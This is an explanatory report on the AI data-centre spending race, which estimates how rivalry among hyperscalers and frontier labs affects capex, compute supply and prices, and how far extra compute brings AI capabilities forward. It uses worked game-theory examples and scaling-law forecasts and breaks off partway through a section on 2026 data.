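# How competition in AI infrastructure spending affects the supply of compute and the pace of frontier AI

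## What is the AI infrastructure spending race, and how does spending become AI capability?

The AI infrastructure spending race is the contest among large technology companies to build AI data centres, partly to serve customers and partly to keep up with one another. An AI data centre is a building or campus filled with specialised chips and the power, cooling and networking equipment that keeps them running. The contest took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, six listed American companies (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) have raised their quarterly investment sevenfold. By the third quarter of 2026 they were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year, as Klein calculated in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026).

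How far AI infrastructure spending speeds up AI depends on how much of it becomes computing capacity for developing new models. Most of the world's computing capacity does not go to the companies that develop the most advanced models, and even those companies use only part of their share to develop new ones.

### Terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets. For AI, these are mainly chips, data centres and power equipment, which last for very different lengths of time. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its latest quarter's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years (remarks reproduced in Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

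Compute is computing capacity for AI. Analysts measure it by the number of chips, the operations they perform, or the money spent on them. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given date. Chips differ greatly in speed, so the research group Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One unit is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022.

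Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or divisions of companies that develop the most capable AI models. They need compute to train models, which means adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers by running huge amounts of text and other data through it. The final training run produces a released model. Research compute is used for the work around that run, including experiments, trial runs and generating training data. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests or do work, and it is what customers pay for. The same chips can often do any of these jobs, so a lab with too few chips has to choose which jobs to prioritize.

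### How much the companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the four largest spenders. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion on capex, which Fitzgerald says is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, so their 2024 total was about $250 billion. Epoch AI says capex at the largest cloud companies grew about 70% in 2025, so the four probably spent a little over $400 billion that year. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, as D'Innocenzio reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

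All of these figures include some spending on things other than AI, such as robots and satellites in Amazon's plan. Totals also vary because some analysts count only cash purchases, while others add finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

The race has also begun to use up the companies' cash. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it pays for property and equipment. The table shows the four companies' 2026 capex plans and their third-quarter free cash flow. The capex figures come from Fitzgerald's tally, and the cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

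| Company | 2026 capex plan in January ($bn) | 2026 capex plan in October ($bn) | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |

Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion lower than its July plan because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Meta has declined to give a figure for 2027.

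Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in a quarter when it earned a profit of $26.2 billion. This can happen because a company pays for a server when it buys it, but its accounts spread the cost over the years of use. Alphabet's capex was 121% of the cash from its operations, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, as Rijo noted in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Besides spending on data centres, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up an inventory of its own AI chips for sale to others, which also reduced its free cash flow.

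Amazon's free cash flow has been falling for longer. It dropped from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, which Amazon attributed mainly to investment in AI, and was negative $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Meta is in no immediate trouble because it holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, as Phillips pointed out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026). But a company that spends more than its operations bring in must draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares, so the pace of building now depends partly on whether investors remain willing to fund it. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on the day after it reported its results.

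Capex records what companies have already bought, but they have committed to spend far more. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future spending commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026, The Next Web). The total includes $1.3 trillion for future leases, some running for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet has committed the most, at more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800 billion, just under half of it for data centre leases that have not yet started.

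The $3 trillion figure is approximate. It includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. It excludes existing leases and debt, and its figure for Microsoft's orders dates from June, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the same count. Adding the total to annual capex figures would count much of the money twice, because an order for servers becomes capex when the servers arrive. Morgan Stanley reached a similar total by a different method, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The bank found about $3 trillion in commitments that do not yet appear on the balance sheets of seven companies, including Nvidia, on top of $770 billion in debt and leases that do.

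### Who builds the capacity and who uses it

Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, do most of the building. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling capacity to others, while Google, Meta and Microsoft also supply their own AI labs. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave run data centres mainly to rent out AI chips.

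OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, often through compute commitments. These are contracts to pay for capacity over several years, in many cases whether or not the lab uses it, and they tie the labs' finances to the builders'. The two labs account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the major cloud providers have yet to fulfil, according to *Ookla*, an IEEE ComSoc technology blog post.

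The division between companies that build data centres and those that rent capacity is becoming less clear. Anthropic's share prospectus, which Klein quotes, describes plans for dedicated data centres, direct purchases of equipment and arrangements for its own power generation. Its stated reasons include depending less on cloud providers and getting around the shortage of compute. Meanwhile, SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's lab xAI, now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own.

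Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in transit or awaiting installation. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million, the basis for Epoch AI's estimate that it used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute. This figure is more reliable than most in this area because Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the data centre power capacity that OpenAI has disclosed, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For the other labs, Epoch AI had to combine company filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of individual data centres, so the ranges are wide. The table gives the results for December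 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers compute for research, training and inference together.

| Lab | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

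Epoch AI concludes that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. This conclusion depends on the installation time. The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of a working stock of 16 million but roughly half of a stock of 12 million.

Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and companies' internal systems. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, far more than OpenAI rented, yet DeepMind may have had no more to work with than OpenAI did. Google assigns about half of its capacity to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay to use its Gemini models. Another part runs internal systems unrelated to frontier AI. Meta likewise needs many chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram and Facebook. Epoch AI also lists smaller model developers, businesses that run freely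 downloadable models, and AI for images, sound and biology as likely users, but does not attempt a full breakdown.

Each lab, in turn, uses only part of its compute to develop better models. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D. That leaves about 5 to 7% of the world's working compute for developing OpenAI's models, and final training runs use only part of that. If the other four labs split their compute the same way, which is a guess, the five labs were using between a fifth and a quarter of the world's AI chips to develop frontier models at the end of 2025.

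These shares are a year old and were already changing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. In 2026, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, three times as much as the year before, and Anthropic signed several large new contracts. A simple projection by Epoch AI shows that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

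For now, a lab can increase its compute quickly by taking a larger share of the existing supply, even if hyperscalers build no faster than before. Once the leading labs use nearly all of that supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require capex to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

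### The chain from rivalry to capability

The claim that competition in spending speeds up AI is really five claims, each resting on the one before.

1. **Rivalry raises spending.** Companies build more than they would if their competitors held back. The alternative is that they are simply filling orders. Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and Google's by 103%, according to 王, and growth like that could justify a lot of construction with no rival in sight.

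2. **Spending buys chips.** Money becomes working compute only as fast as chip factories, builders and power suppliers can deliver. When they cannot keep pace, companies that bid against one another may push up prices and change who gets the chips without adding many to the total. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the early part of 2026, which Epoch AI puts down to tight supply and heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic.

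3. **Frontier labs obtain the chips.** A data centre that ranks advertisements or serves a bank's cloud software adds to the compute stock but does little directly for frontier models.

4. **The labs use the chips to develop models.** They may need them for customers instead. A popular product can absorb new capacity as fast as it arrives, though it also brings in revenue that pays for more.

5. **Capability rises.** More compute has to produce noticeably better models, or the same models noticeably earlier. How much it does so depends on how quickly the returns diminish, and on whether labs are short of something else, such as good ideas, data or skilled researchers.

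The effects multiply along the chain, so a weak effect at any step limits the total. For example, if rivalry adds little to spending, it does little to speed up AI progress, even if labs are good at turning compute into progress.

Spending on data centres may also affect the labs' decisions, because a company that has already paid for capacity may feel pressure to fill it by training a larger model or releasing one sooner. In standard economic reasoning, that money is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover, so it should not affect what the company does next. The company should instead consider the opportunity cost, which is what the chips would earn in their best other use. That use can be very lucrative. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of its successor.

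## Does rivalry make companies build more compute than they otherwise would?

Rivalry probably makes companies build more compute, and build it sooner, than they would if their competitors held back. How much more is hard to say, because nobody can observe the same companies without rivalry, and in 2026 the big cloud companies had more orders than they could fill, which gave them a reason to build anyway. Rivalry also adds fewer chips than one would expect from the amount spent, because some of the money only raises the price of scarce equipment.

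### Why one company's spending affects another's

Some of what the companies hope to gain depends on how they compare with their rivals. If the lab with the best model wins most of the customers, even a very good second-best model is worth much less. Dubach (2026) argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that a company that slows down in such a market is betting that AI will matter less than its competitors believe, a bet most boards are unwilling to make.

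Companies also fear losing the customers and researchers they already have. *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) describes a choice between investing aggressively and waiting for clearer returns. If every company waits, spending stays in line with proven demand. But a company that waits alone risks losing capacity, talent and important customers, and catching up can be slow and expensive. Buntz thinks executives also have personal reasons to spend. If they overspend along with everyone else, they can say they followed the industry consensus, an excuse they wouldn't have if they waited and missed a boom.

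Chips, land and power are also scarce, and often go to whoever orders first. In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, the investor David Cahn points out that a company that waits may find its rivals have already bought the land, electricity, diesel generators and cooling systems it needs. Smaller builders are most at risk, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft can outbid them.

### A worked example

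A simple model shows how a contest can make every company spend more and leave all of them worse off. Four identical firms each decide how much compute to buy. Each firm's profit, in billions of dollars, is:

V·x/X + a·ln(x) − p·x

Here x is the firm's own compute, X is the four firms' total, and p is the price of one unit. The first term represents a contest for a prize worth V, such as the profits from leading the AI market, in which each firm wins a share equal to its share of the total compute. The second term is the value of the firm's ordinary business, which does not depend on its rivals. It grows with compute, but each extra unit adds less than the one before (ln is the natural logarithm, and a sets the size of the business). The last term is the cost of the firm's compute.

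Let V = 800, a = 50 and p = 1. These numbers are invented, and only illustrate the mechanism.

A firm keeps buying until one more unit would bring in no more than it costs, which happens when V·(X − x)/X² + a/x = p. Since the firms are identical, X = n·x, where n is the number of firms. The condition then simplifies to:

p·x = V(n − 1)/n² + a

With four firms, each spends 800 × 3/16 + 50 = 200. If the firms could not take any of the prize from one another, and each received a quarter of it however much it built, each would buy compute only for its ordinary business and would spend 50.

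All four firms are worse off racing. Each spends as much as the others, so each gets a quarter of the prize with or without the race. But after adding income from ordinary business and subtracting the cost of compute, each firm makes about 265 in the race, compared with 346 without it.

A firm cannot solve the problem by limiting only its own spending. The table shows one firm's profit when it spends either 50 or 200 and its three rivals all spend 50 or all spend 200.

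| | Rivals spend 50 each | Rivals spend 200 each |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm spends 50** | 346 | 207 |
| **Firm spends 200** | 522 | 265 |

The firm earns more by spending 200, whatever its rivals do. Even if all four agreed to spend 50, each would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

Adding competitors raises total spending on the contest, although each firm spends less on it. With two firms, the contest adds 400 to their combined spending. With four it adds 600, and with a very large number it adds almost the full value of the prize, which is 800.

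Spending figures alone are not enough to determine how much rivalry matters. If the prize in the example were worth only 267 and a were 150, ordinary business would matter much more. Each firm would still spend 200, but rivalry would account for a quarter of that instead of three quarters.

In the example, the contest raises every firm's spending, but one firm's increase does not lead the others to spend more. If one firm raises its spending from 200 to 300 for reasons of its own, the others do best to cut theirs slightly, to about 186 each, because the prize has become harder to win. In this respect the example differs from the usual picture of an arms race, such as the cycle Cahn describes, in which Microsoft and Amazon each escalate in response to the other.

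A cycle like Cahn's requires a further assumption. One possibility is that a rival's large order persuades other companies that the prize is bigger than they thought. Another is that the order uses up chips or land they had planned to buy later, so they rush to order what is left. Both are plausible in the real market.

### What executives have said

Executives have said that they would rather build too much than too little. In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, whether the industry might be overbuilt within a year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to the transcript of the *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024).

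Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar argument on a podcast in September 2025. He said it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but "I actually think the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). If a company built on the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would take five years, and it became possible in three, he said the company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

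These remarks are good evidence that the companies justify their spending partly by the fear of falling behind, but weak evidence of how much that fear increases it. Both men were publicly defending very large budgets, and Pichai was speaking to his company's investors.

Some of Pichai's reasoning would also apply to a company with no rivals. He said any spare infrastructure would have a long useful life and that Alphabet could use it across its other products. This makes overbuilding less costly for Alphabet.

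Alphabet has also explained its budget without mentioning rivals. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, said in remarks published by Alphabet that the company first adds up demand from its own businesses and cloud customers, then works out how much compute that requires and what it will cost. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, the company likewise said that its initial capex plan for 2026 was meant to "meet customer demand" and take advantage of growing opportunities. Demand and rivalry could both explain the budget, because a forecast of demand has to include a guess about how many customers the company will win from its competitors.

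For some companies, overbuilding is a greater danger than underbuilding. According to Dubach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Alphabet could absorb such a mistake much more easily. Rivalry therefore has the strongest effect on spending at companies that can absorb the losses from overbuilding, while lenders and investors limit how much the others can build.

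### What happened when Microsoft slowed down

Microsoft did hold back in early 2025. According to analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen, it let agreements for more than a gigawatt of capacity at larger sites expire and walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each (Fortune, 2025). A gigawatt is more than half the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

The same analysts found that rivals took over some of what Microsoft gave up, with Google stepping in abroad and Meta in the United States (Babu, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, Reuters). The analysts relied on supply-chain enquiries, so the amounts are uncertain. But the worked example predicts this kind of response. If one of the four firms cuts its spending from 200 to 100, each of the others raises its own from 200 to about 214. Together they replace about 43 of the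 missing 100, so total spending falls by less than the first firm's cut.

By 2026 Microsoft was short of capacity. This account comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg report, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *‘Business as Usual’ in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161* and by 李 in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Amy Hood, then chief financial officer, had feared overbuilding, and many people at Microsoft later saw the pause as a mistake. Microsoft restricted new cloud subscriptions in important parts of the United States and Europe, and a large Chinese retailer took its business to Oracle. Microsoft's own services suffered too. Its code-hosting service, GitHub, went down for eight hours in August because it had too few servers, and Xbox began to cap cloud gaming.

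Microsoft has since sped up sharply. Its commitments for leases that have not yet started rose from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion in one quarter, its largest increase ever, according to 鲍 in *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft plans to expand its capacity from about 12 gigawatts to more than 38 by 2032, although Microsoft disputes the planning figures and has not given its own.

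The episode is evidence for both explanations of the boom. Microsoft ran short because customers wanted more computing than it could supply, which would be a reason to build even without competitors. But the retailer could leave only because Oracle had room for it. A cloud company with no rivals could have put the retailer on a waiting list and collected the revenue later. Because Microsoft had a competitor, it lost the customer instead, which makes another pause harder to justify.

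### Are the companies simply meeting demand?

Customers were struggling to get capacity in 2026, whereas one would expect many empty data centres if companies were building mainly to outdo one another. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the large blocks of capacity that Amazon Web Services sells under long-term commitments were largely sold out through 2027, with part of 2028 already allocated, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Amazon still reserved some capacity for customers who rent by the hour, but users reported difficulty getting even ordinary servers that way, and similar problems at other providers.

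When Alphabet raised its capex plan in July, it was so short of capacity that it was renting from other cloud companies. Renting cost more than running its own capacity and reduced its profit margins (S&P Global, 2026), so Alphabet would have had no reason to do it if its own data centres were idle.

Google's cloud revenue grew by 82% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed this growth to strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI products. Growth was faster in the third quarter, when businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

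Parekh reports that Oracle collected $11 billion in customer prepayments in one quarter, twice the cash its operations generated. Some customers also supplied their own chips for Oracle to install. Prepayments are stronger evidence of demand than a sales forecast because the customers are risking their own money.

Much of the construction is also for ordinary computing. AI chips account for only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts, and 李 puts their planned share in 2032 at about a third of 38 gigawatts. If these disputed figures are right, nearly 60% of the expansion would be for other kinds of computing. Some of this still depends on AI, because AI tools that carry out tasks also use conventional processors. But databases and business software need data centres regardless of which company leads in AI.

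Demand therefore probably explains a large part of the building, but that does not rule out rivalry, because the biggest customers are competing with each other. OpenAI has committed to over $750 billion in compute purchases and Anthropic to more than $500 billion, according to Parekh. To Amazon or Oracle, an order from either lab is real demand, but each lab has placed its orders partly because it expects the other to keep growing. If both agreed to train smaller models, some of that demand would disappear, along with the justification for the data centres built to serve it.

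Some of the demand may also depend on money from the sellers. Buntz describes how suppliers and large platforms can invest in their customers or give them credit, which the customers then spend on the suppliers' products. This makes orders look stronger and encourages more building. Buntz presents this as a general pattern in fast-growing infrastructure markets and does not accuse any particular company of it.

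Full data centres show that customers want the capacity at current prices while the race is under way. Measuring the effect of rivalry would require knowing how much they would order if the race stopped, which sales figures and waiting lists can't show.

### How much extra compute does the extra money buy?

In the worked example, the contest makes the four firms spend four times as much. They get four times as many chips only if the price stays the same. In reality, chip factories take years to build, so companies that all want more chips at once bid up the price.

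The size of this effect depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant at e, a fourfold increase in spending multiplies the number of chips by 4 to the power of e/(1 + e), and the rest of the increase goes to higher prices. The table applies this formula to the example, assuming that each firm takes the price as given and that a unit costs 1 when there is no contest.

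| Supply elasticity | Chips bought | Price per chip | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply at a fixed price | 4 times as many | unchanged | 265 |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 2 times as high | 230 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as many | 3 times as high | 209 |
| 0 (fixed supply) | no more | 4 times as high | 196 |

When supply is tight, the race speeds up AI less and costs the firms more. With a supply elasticity of 0.25, they spend four times as much for about a third more compute, and most of the additional money goes to their suppliers. Klein finds that the extra spending in the current boom has mostly gone to a handful of companies that make the equipment inside data centres, including Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. That alone does not show that these suppliers are charging more, because they would also receive more money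 if they sold more at the same prices.

Other evidence suggests that supply was tight in 2026. According to Klein, AI processors and memory chips were both scarce, and the price of renting AI chips had risen. Microsoft also lacked enough data centre space with electricity to put more chips to work, and outside suppliers delivered some capacity late, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). Hoffman (2026) argues in *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them* that the companies' spending is spreading inflation well beyond Silicon Valley.

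These shortages reinforce one another because a data centre needs every input at once. Extra processors are no use without memory and electricity, so the scarcest input limits how much compute the money can buy.

Supply becomes more flexible over time. High prices give suppliers a reason to expand and the profits to pay for it, and Klein reports that investment further up the supply chain is already rising. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so supply was not fixed, although some of that growth came from faster chips. An elasticity of 0.25 may be reasonable over a few months but much too low over five years. If so, the race mostly raises prices at first and adds more compute later, when new factories and power connections are ready.

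Rivalry could give frontier labs a lot more compute even when the total supply barely grows. Companies that expect a large reward for winning can outbid universities, small cloud providers and ordinary businesses for chips. They can also divert capacity from their other products.

### Does the race add compute or only bring it forward?

Cahn thinks the race mainly affects timing, so he sees the disagreement over capex as "a debate about speed, not about magnitude". He asks readers to imagine that they own the world's only AI company and are certain that AI will be as important as the internet. He believes they would take their time, waiting for some revenue and seeing how new liquid cooling systems performed. They would build power stations in the right places first, then data centres close to fibre-optic cables. They would avoid committing to several years of construction at once, because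 the best design for a data centre changes along with AI models and chips.

There is a sound economic argument that rivalry makes companies build more compute than they otherwise would. When technology is improving quickly, companies benefit from waiting, because next year's chips will be better and they will know more about what customers want. Rivalry reduces that benefit, since a competitor may take the customers or the land in the meantime. A company can therefore be confident about AI in the long run and still think the industry is building too fast.

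But a lone company would probably be less patient than the one in Cahn's thought experiment. With customers queuing as they were in 2026, it would lose revenue for every month of delay, so it would have a good reason to build quickly too. Unlike competing companies, it could also raise its prices until the queue disappeared.

The distinction between building sooner and building more also stops holding over time, because chips have to be replaced. A company that buys early has to replace its equipment early, and Cahn expects that companies with clusters of 100,000 chips will struggle to find uses for their older clusters of 25,000 or 50,000. Companies that compete for customers every year, as cloud providers do, may also keep more compute for as long as the competition lasts, in addition to building it sooner.

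A change in timing can still matter a great deal for the pace of AI. If the world's compute triples every year, as it roughly did in 2025, bringing construction forward by a year triples the compute available at any given date, and bringing it forward by six months increases it about 1.7 times.

### Is more than a company would choose too much?

The four firms in the example would all prefer to spend 50, but that does not make 50 the right amount for society. A company counts only the benefits it can charge for, but its customers usually gain more than they pay, and other companies learn from its research. A single owner of all the world's AI data centres would ignore most of those gains, and could raise its profits by keeping capacity scarce and prices high.

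Suppose a firm's ordinary business is worth four times as much to society as to the firm, so the full benefit is 200·ln(x) instead of 50·ln(x). At a price of 1, the best amount of compute for society is then 200 per firm. The race produces that amount, so it corrects the firms' tendency to build too little. If the full benefit were only 100·ln(x), the best amount would be 100 per firm, and the race would produce twice that.

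Cahn sees benefits of this kind for startups. Infrastructure companies bear much of the risk of overbuilding, while competition keeps down the prices startups pay to rent computing power and AI models. He calls this effectively a subsidy.

Building compute can also harm people outside the companies, through pollution from power stations and higher prices for other buyers of electricity and memory chips. Faster progress in AI may be a benefit or a danger, depending on whether safety research and regulation can keep up. Neither the companies' regret about racing one another nor full data centres would therefore show whether they had built the right amount for society.

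## How much sooner do AI capabilities arrive when there is more compute?

Doubling the world's AI compute would probably make a given level of AI capability arrive two to seven months sooner. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much progress in algorithms depends on having more chips. A lasting increase in the growth rate of compute would matter much more, because the time gained would keep increasing.

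### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a regular relationship between training compute and model performance. Typically, each equal improvement in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10, but it requires ten times as much additional compute.

A common measure of AI performance is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the AI has an even chance of completing. The AI usually finishes them much faster. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

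Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much longer the time horizon becomes when training compute increases but algorithms stay the same. They compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. Their estimate implies that doubling training compute makes the horizon about 37% longer, so doubling the horizon through compute alone would take about 4.6 times as much compute.

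Since compute is multiplying every year anyway, companies that keep building will reach the next step eventually. Extra chips let them reach it sooner.

### Converting extra compute into months

If the compute stock grows by a factor of g each year, a stock that is k times larger reaches any given size earlier by:

ln(k)/ln(g) years

The table shows the result in months. Growth of 3.3 times a year is slightly faster than in 2025, when the world's stock of compute roughly tripled. It is also about as fast as OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew from 2018 to 2025, judging by a chart in Whitfill and colleagues' study.

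| Size of stock compared with no race | Growing 2.2 times a year | Growing 3.3 times a year | Growing 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4 months | 2.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 times | 10.5 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |

In the previous section's worked example, the race quadrupled spending but increased the number of chips bought by a factor of only 1.3 when supply was tight. Those extra chips would make AI capabilities arrive less than three months sooner.

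These figures describe a one-time increase in compute. If the stock of compute doubles once and then grows at its old rate, companies stay seven months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, even ten years later.

A lasting rise in the growth rate brings compute forward by more time the longer it continues. If the stock multiplies by 4 each year instead of 3.3, it reaches the slower path's five-year size about 8 months early and its ten-year size about 17 months early. But the race would have to keep intensifying to maintain the faster growth. After ten years, the companies would need nearly seven times the compute they would otherwise have had, which is hard to sustain when several of them already spend more than their operations bring in.

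The estimate that doubling compute brings capabilities forward by seven months is closer to an upper bound than a best guess. It is based on when companies will have a given amount of compute, but a model's capability also depends on the algorithms available at the time. A lab that gets next year's compute early still has to train with this year's algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3.5 each year, although their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. If algorithms improved at the estimated rate regardless of how much compute labs had, doubling compute would bring capabilities forward by 3.4 months instead of seven.

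Capabilities would arrive the full seven months sooner only if algorithms also improved sooner, either because researchers could run more experiments or because some improvements only help at large scale. Labs would also have to use the same share of the extra chips to develop models as they do of their current chips.

### How a compute slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues asked the opposite question, which is how much later capabilities would arrive if compute grew more slowly. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and on no other input. Their model has two equations:

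Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much each unit of training compute achieves. In the first equation, the horizon depends on C multiplied by A. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much the extra compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

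If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Assuming that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the equations then combine into:

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Here γ is the effect of training compute on the horizon with algorithms held fixed, estimated at 0.454. Growth means the logarithmic rate, so a stock that multiplies by 3.3 each year would multiply by about 1.8 if its growth were halved.

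The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, from which Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. They can then forecast without knowing λ or β:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. If compute growth halved, it would double every 14 months.

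The Llama and Qwen comparisons partly support a constant γ. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope accounts for about 91% of the variation in horizons within the groups compared, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba balanced model size against training data. But the line flattens slightly for the largest models, and two model families are limited evidence.

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's future compute from the company's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported. They assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate and that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps rising at its historical pace. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

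| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. An AI reaches 50% reliability on tasks of a given length well before it reaches 80%, so more of the progress towards 50% comes while compute is still growing fast.

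If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are much longer, rising from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

Whitfill and colleagues also checked what happens if researchers' labour matters as well as compute. Using the growth of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6 times a year, they found that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. This supports the main result only if people, rather than AI systems, supply the research labour.

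### Does the formula fit what happened in 2026?

The projected slowdown does not start until about 2028, so nobody can check the delays yet. Data from 2026 do test the trend the projection starts from and the claim that horizon growth follows compute growth.

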